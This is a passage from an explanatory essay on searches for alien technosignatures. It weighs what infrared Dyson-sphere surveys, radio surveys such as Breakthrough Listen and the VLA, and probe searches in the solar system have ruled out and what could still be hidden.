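Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to explain only a few of their candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues attribute this low estimate to the group of stars it was based on. The chance that a suitably bright galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000, so we would expect two or three cases among the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths. But some faint stars may be in that group only because a galaxy's light was added to theirs. Among all 5 million stars, we would expect 60 cases. That is too high, because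 other steps in the search would have removed many of them, but it shows that seven cases would not be surprising.

Whether dust-hidden galaxies explain all seven candidates remains uncertain. They would need to number at least 0.5 per square degree of sky, but surveys have found only about 0.03. Those surveys counted brighter galaxies, and most of the candidates are about one magnitude fainter than the surveys' limit. Zackrisson and colleagues think it reasonable to expect ten times as many of these galaxies for each magnitude fainter.

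No convincing candidate is left, but many Dyson spheres could still exist. The limit of one star in 100,000 would allow up to a million of them in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If there were only about 90, as in the earlier example of long-lived civilisations, a search of 5 million stars would have less than a 0.5% chance of including any.

Searches with a 10% threshold also miss a long stage of growth. Griffith and colleagues estimated that humanity would need about 10^17 times its current area of solar panels to enclose the Sun, while the nearest star was only a few thousand times farther away than our most distant probes. If a civilisation's collecting area grew by 1% a year from our level, it would take about 3,700 years to reach 10% coverage, then only another 230 to reach 100%. A civilisation that kept growing would pass through this stage quickly by cosmic standards. One that levelled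 off at 5% could stay below the threshold for billions of years, and could have begun sending out probes long before it levelled off.

### What radio surveys could have heard

Radio searches can detect civilisations that use far less energy, but only if they transmit strongly enough, at the right frequency and at the right time. Astronomers describe a transmitter by its equivalent isotropic power, which is the power it would need to send the same signal equally in all directions. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico transmitted about a megawatt, but its dish focused that power into a narrow beam, giving it an equivalent power of about 10^13 watts. Only a receiver within the beam would have picked up the full signal.

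The Breakthrough Listen project could have detected a signal about half as strong as Arecibo's from any of 692 nearby stars. It found none, but it could detect only narrow-band signals between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz that arrived during the observations. Wright and colleagues calculate that this result does not rule out even a network of permanent one-megawatt beacons spaced about one light year apart and broadcasting in all directions.

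Two surveys from 2026 cover many more stars but are less sensitive. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) uses an array of low-frequency antennas in California. At the frequencies it searched, it rules out steady narrow-band transmitters above about 10^14 watts at 33 light years and about 10^18 watts at 3,300 light years, a radius that includes some 100 million stars. It could detect transmitters like Earth's powerful surveillance radars, at 10^8 to 10^9 watts, only if they were no farther away than the outer solar system, so it would miss them even around the nearest star.

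*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) uses images from the Very Large Array radio telescope to look for steady signals spread over many frequency channels. These are closer to the broadband leakage that Garrett recommends searching for. The survey sets no limit on transmitters less powerful than about 280 Arecibo radars. Its limit covers practically all of the 206,000 stars in its main sample only for transmitters more powerful than about 2 million Arecibo radars. The survey found none, so at most about one star in 34,000 has a transmitter that powerful, assuming the survey would detect half of those that exist.

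Astronomers have also followed up individual planets. Vidal and colleagues report that a search using two observatories found no good candidate transmissions from K2-18b, the planet with the disputed sign of marine life.

If the radio phase is as short as Garrett suggests, better receivers would hardly help. If every one of those 206,000 stars had produced a civilisation at a random time in the past 5 billion years, and each was detectable for 100 years, the chance that even one was detectable today would be about 0.4%. Radio silence from these stars is therefore no evidence that civilisations that transmit only briefly are rare.

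### Eight thousand litres of ocean

Wright and colleagues estimated what fraction of a complete radio search astronomers had done by 2018. They treated each possible signal as a point in an eight-dimensional "haystack". Three of the dimensions give the transmitter's position, and the others are signal strength, frequency, bandwidth, how often the signal repeats, and polarisation. They defined a complete search as one that would find every transmitter at least as powerful as Arecibo's within about 33,000 light years, at any frequency from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, even if it transmitted only once a year.

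Together, the major surveys have covered 6 × 10^-18 of this volume. If the volume were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly a large hot tub. An earlier estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues compared the search to dipping a single drinking glass into the sea. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the range behind that estimate as 5 × 10^-26 to 1.5 × 10^-18, depending on whether transmitters last 100 years or 3 billion. In the ocean comparison, that is between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres.

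These fractions are not the probability that a search would have found someone. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the haystack does not show where signals are likely to be, so much of its volume may have no chance of containing any. The haystack also gives heavy weight to high frequencies. Distance has an even larger effect. In Wright and colleagues' formula, the volume grows as the fifth power of distance, because there is more space further out and a given transmitter is harder to detect there. Everything within 1,000 light years is therefore only about one part in 40 million of the haystack, so the fraction would be tiny even if astronomers had found every strong transmitter near the Sun.

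How much the silence should change someone's view depends on the kind of signal they expected. Strong, permanent beacons around most nearby stars are now less plausible, since they would occupy many parts of the search space at once. But the silence is very weak evidence against a few thousand civilisations scattered across the Galaxy whose signals are weak, intermittent or aimed elsewhere.

### Machines in the solar system

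Few searches have looked for small probes. Wright and colleagues also question Hart's assumption that visitors would have settled here permanently. They point out that people can reach any point on Earth within days, yet most of its surface shows no obvious sign of humans.

Someone who surveyed the whole Earth would soon find cities, so the comparison better explains how a few machines could go unnoticed than how large-scale mining could.

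Even Earth would preserve little evidence of old visits. Vidal and colleagues cite work on whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that existed here long before humans. Erosion and plate tectonics make it unlikely that anyone would find artefacts more than about 4 million years old, so a search on Earth covers only the last 0.1% of its history. The Moon and asteroids lack both processes, so a search there could reach much further back.

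*Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a search for radio signals from 3I/ATLAS, a comet from another star system, using China's 500-metre radio telescope. The search found no transmitter. This excludes a sufficiently strong, active one at the frequencies and times observed, but not a dead machine. The result also covers only one object, and many others must have passed through the solar system unseen.

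These gaps matter most for the quiet expansion that Ivliev describes. Kipping's model puts tight limits on the chance of a transition, but it assumes that expanders transform every galaxy they reach. If expanders commonly spread quietly instead, the lack of known artefacts can't support those limits. The limits remain strong for expanders that would have taken over the Earth.

### What each kind of outcome could hide

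These surveys test extinction less directly than any other outcome. A civilisation that died on its home planet would leave nothing for them to detect. If it had first surrounded its star with collectors, the collectors would keep absorbing light and glowing in the infrared for as long as they stayed in orbit, so heat searches also limit how many large abandoned structures could exist.

| Outcome of a transition | What searches have excluded | What could still be hidden |
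|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-wide energy capture | Capture of over 85% of the starlight in any of about 100,000 galaxies, and of over 50% in all but 50 of them | Smaller shares in most galaxies, and any share in the far more numerous distant ones |
| Single-star engineering | Nearly complete shells around 545 nearby stars; in the most favourable case, partial shells around more than one star in 100,000 | Up to a million shells in the Galaxy, and more if they are colder than 100 kelvin or cover less than 10% of the star |
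| Brief radio phase | Strong narrow-band signals from a few hundred nearby stars at the times and frequencies searched; far stronger ones from many more | Earth-like leakage from any star, intermittent or weak beacons, and almost every phase that lasted only a century |
| Sparse probes | An alien population on Earth, dismantled planets, and large-scale rebuilding of the asteroid belt | Small or inactive machines almost anywhere in the solar system, and visits to Earth more than 4 million years ago |
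| Extinction | Large glowing ruins, within the same limits as working shells | Any number of civilisations that died before building on that scale |
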